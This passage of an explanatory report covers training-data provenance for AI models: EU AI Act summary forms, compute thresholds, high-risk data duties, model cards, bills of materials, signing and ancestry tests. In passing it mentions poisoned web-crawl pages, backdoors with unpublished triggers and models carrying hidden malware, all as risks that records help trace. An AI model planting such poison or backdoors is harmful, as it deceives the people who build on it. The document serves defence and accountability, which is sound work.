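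The form leaves out much that matters for inherited faults. Providers have to name only large public datasets, meaning those that exceed 3% of all the public data of the same type, such as text or images. FineMath supplied 2.6% of the tokens in the final mix for Olmo 3, so a provider that used public text in similar proportions could leave FineMath unnamed. For the total amount of text, the provider ticks one of three boxes, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, Open Future objects to these broad ranges. It had proposed precise figures for the size and composition of datasets.

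The form records very little about how providers filter data. It covers the removal of illegal content, but not the selection of data to make a model more capable. It also doesn't count cleaning data with an AI model as training on synthetic data. A provider that sorted Common Crawl with a classifier trained on Llama's ratings would therefore not have to mention the classifier or Llama.

### Why most small classifiers fall outside these rules

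According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is 6 × parameters × tokens. The larger version of ModernBERT has 395 million parameters, which gives

6 × 395,000,000 × 2,000,000,000,000 ≈ 4.7 × 10²¹,

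or about a twentieth of the threshold. ModernBERT also fills in missing words instead of writing text. Its makers therefore probably don't have to publish a summary, and the 2 trillion tokens can stay unknown to everyone who builds a classifier on it.

A developer who fine-tunes a larger model doesn't normally become a provider either. The threshold for becoming one is a third of the computation used for the original training. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that means fine-tuning on roughly 5 trillion. A dataset of 100,000 comments of 50 tokens each has 5 million tokens, a millionth of that.

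### Duties that depend on the use

The Act's other data duties apply to "high-risk" systems, regardless of a classifier's size. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields concerned. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law in force since 27 July, postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The new dates are in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

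| Use of a small classifier | High-risk data duties | From |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking spam texts | No | |
| Flagging toxic comments on a forum | No | |
| Ranking job applicants | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Estimating stroke risk in a regulated medical device | Probably | 2 August 2028 |

According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the provider of a high-risk system must have suitable practices for managing its training and test data. These practices must cover how the data were collected, where they came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, what they are supposed to measure, and which gaps or biases they contain. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors.

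This doesn't expressly ban data of unknown origin, but a company that trained a device on the Kaggle stroke dataset would have trouble complying. A company with ImageNet-style labels, about 12% of which are wrong, would have to defend its interpretation of "possible".

A classifier can also become high-risk after its maker releases it. Suppose a forum operator sells a toxicity classifier, and an employer uses it to screen applicants' old posts. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the employer becomes the system's provider because it has changed the system's purpose. The forum operator must then hand over documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. These duties don't apply if the operator clearly specified beforehand that nobody may turn its classifier into a high-risk system.

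The provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for it must agree in writing on the information and help the supplier will give. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) says this requirement is meant to let providers that rely on other people's parts comply fully with the law, but notes that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles the law defines.

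The biggest exception covers free and open-source components, apart from general-purpose models. The publisher of a small classifier such as Detoxify doesn't have to sign anything if it is released under such a licence. This is reasonable, since a volunteer can't negotiate with every user and might stop publishing if the law demanded it. But most of the components that small developers use are free, so the company that sells the finished system has to account for data that its suppliers don't have to explain, though it can still refuse to use a component with no record of its origin.

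### What the first summaries contain

New general-purpose models have needed a public summary since 2 August 2025. Older models have until 2 August 2027, and their providers may declare gaps where the information no longer exists or would be too hard to recover. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission can demand information and access to a model, fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn or recalled. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million.

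The AI Office prefers to talk first, but it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a channel for companies that build on general-purpose AI models to report problems.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, scored the first of these summaries against 242 questions. By January 2026 they had found only four, none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. The summary for Apertus, a family of open Swiss models, scored 93% for transparency, and the Phi-4 document scored 33%. In the Phi-4 document, Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data by stating that it follows the laws on personal information.

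These scores measure how well a provider filled in the form. The model Bria 3.2 scored 87%, partly because it was trained only on licensed data, and the form requires very little detail about such data. One person scored each summary and a second checked the result, so the scores also depend on one group's judgement. A summary can score well without fully recording where a model came from. Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B got a B+, although its developers made it by modifying an earlier model that the summary doesn't describe.

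The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where two of the three researchers work, has continued the count. In August, its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that most providers named Common Crawl without saying which version they had used, and that none listed the websites they crawled. Common Crawl has over 100 snapshots, so a reader who learns that one contains poisoned pages can't tell which models were trained on it.

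By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that seemed to need one. Pleias, a small company, had the best grades, A+ for both transparency and usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had C+ and D+, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had C+ and C, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 had C and D+.

### Datasheets, model cards and bills of materials

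Developers had begun to write such records voluntarily before the law required any. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with answers to standard questions about why someone made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for and who maintains it. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the equivalent for models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card describes the intended uses, the training and test data, and the results, preferably broken down by group, so that a toxicity classifier's card would show separately how often it wrongly flags African-American English. (The TRIPOD+AI checklist does a similar job for clinical prediction models.)

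A bill of materials lists the name, version, supplier, licence and checksum of each part in a format meant for software to read, whereas datasheets and cards are written for people. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, were first made for ordinary software but now also have fields for models and datasets. If every developer kept such lists, a company that learned of a bad dataset could search for its checksum and find all its affected products within minutes. Users of recalled datasets such as LAION-5B could have done the same.

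A bill of materials is only as complete as the records of its parts. If each model in a line of five generations independently had a 67% chance of having a card, the share that Laufer and colleagues found on Hugging Face, the chance that all five did would be

0.67⁵ ≈ 0.135, or 13.5%.

In practice, model cards aren't independent, since a careful developer may document a whole family of models. But many cards include little information about the training data. Blankvoort and colleagues cite a study of older Hugging Face models in which only 44.2% had a card.

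Even simple entries are often missing or wrong. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, traced the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets to their origins. It found that more than 70% of licences were missing on popular hosting sites, with error rates above 50%. Hugging Face's copy of the SMS Spam Collection, which lists its licence as "unknown", is typical. Anyone can check a licence by finding the dataset's original page, so entries that are harder to check, such as who labelled the data, are unlikely to be more reliable.

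### What a signature proves

A cryptographic signature lets users check who released a file. The signing program computes a checksum for every file in the model's folder, lists the checksums, and signs the list with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature and recompute the checksums, and the check fails if someone has changed even one weight.

Anyone who steals a secret signing key can use it to sign anything. The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing tool, which reached version 1.0 in April 2025, lets developers sign without a permanent key. The developer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that expires within minutes, and a public log records the signature. Someone who takes over the account can still sign.

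Signing would have helped against the fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, provided OpenAI signed the original and users checked the signature. It would not have helped against the language models with a hidden Windows program, because their uploader could have signed them validly.

A signature also doesn't show whether the data is any good. If the uploader of the stroke dataset had signed it, users would know that they had the same 5,110 rows as everyone else and that the rows all came from the same account. They still wouldn't know whether any row described a real patient. Similarly, a signed model card proves who made its claims but doesn't prove that the claims are true.

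### Testing a model's ancestry

Outsiders can check one entry in a model's record, its base model, even if the developer says nothing. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Sally Zhu and colleagues compare the weights of two models of the same design. Models trained from different starting weights arrange their hidden units differently, but a fine-tuned model mostly keeps its parent's arrangement.

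The test measures how similar the two models are, position by position. It then shuffles the hidden units of one model, which rearranges the weights without changing what the model does, and measures again. For *m* shuffled copies, of which *k* are at least as similar to the other model as the unshuffled version,

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (1 + *m*).

If 99 shuffled copies are all less similar than the original, *p* is 1/100, meaning that two separately trained models would produce a result this extreme only 1% of the time. Zhu and colleagues ran their tests on all 210 pairs among 21 open models and identified every related pair.

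Comparing weights shows that two models share an ancestor, but not which came first or what data either learned from. It also requires both sets of weights, which companies often keep secret. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Ivica Nikolić and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only the models' outputs. It checks whether a model agrees with its suspected parent more often than unrelated models do. On more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of those the test identified as derived were derived, and it found 80% to 90% of all the derived models. Such a test could help explain why text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3 gave nearly identical wrong answers. But similar answers could also mean that one model was trained on the other's outputs, or both on the same data, so an output test is weaker evidence of shared weights than a direct comparison.

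### A record for a toxicity classifier

Suppose a developer fine-tunes ModernBERT to flag toxic comments on a gardening forum. She uses Jigsaw's Civil Comments data, some comments of her own, and extra examples written by a language model. The details of her record are hypothetical, but a real one would have the same gaps.

| Part | What she can record | What she could not know |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | ModernBERT-large, with checksum | Which texts it learned from, and whether any were poisoned |
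| Inherited labels | Civil Comments, with source, download date and checksum | Who the raters were |
| Generated examples | 2,000 comments, with the model's name, the prompt and the date | What that model learned from, and any hidden traits it passed on |
| Her own labels | 3,000 forum comments, each labelled by two moderators | Nothing important |
| Software | Exact version of every package | Flaws that nobody has found yet |
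| Test | 500 other forum comments, labelled by the moderators | How it performs on other forums |
| Release | Signed with the forum's key | Who will reuse it, and for what |

Other people could fill some of these gaps. ModernBERT's developers know which texts they trained it on, and Jigsaw may still have records of its raters. But no record would reveal an undiscovered software flaw or a backdoor whose trigger nobody has published.

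The record is still useful. If someone reports a fault in Civil Comments next year, she can tell at once that her classifier is affected and retrain it without the bad examples. If she had written only "public toxicity data", she would first have to work out which dataset she had used.

### Cost, secrecy and trust

Small developers with little time for paperwork can fill in most of this table as they work, since most of the entries are names, dates and checksums that they already have in front of them and would struggle to recover two years later. Small companies also have less to report on the EU's form, and anyone who modifies a general-purpose model has to report only the data they added. Several of the best grades for public summaries went to small or publicly funded projects, though these may have found the task easier than large companies would because many of them chose from the start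 to work in the open.

Large companies object that their choice of data is a trade secret. The Commission partly agreed, so its form doesn't require them to disclose the mix of sources and requires little detail about licensed data. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave similarly general answers under a California law. An exact public list of training data could also help attackers, as LAION's list of links could have.

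These reasons justify limiting what companies publish, but they don't justify keeping no record. The Act already requires companies to give the AI Office confidential documentation on request, and to tell businesses that build on their models where the data came from and how it was curated. Makers of most open-source models are exempt, so many small developers have to rely on a voluntary model card.

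The objection that providers report on themselves is harder to answer. The European Commission says that the AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but won't check whether specific content was used in training. Stated origins can be unreliable, as with the papers that credited the stroke data to Bangladeshi clinics or to McKinsey. Outsiders can check some entries with checksums, signatures and ancestry tests, or by looking up a Common Crawl snapshot if the provider names it. For entries they can't check, the AI Office at least has grounds to act if a statement in a required record is false. False statements in voluntary model cards often have no consequences.
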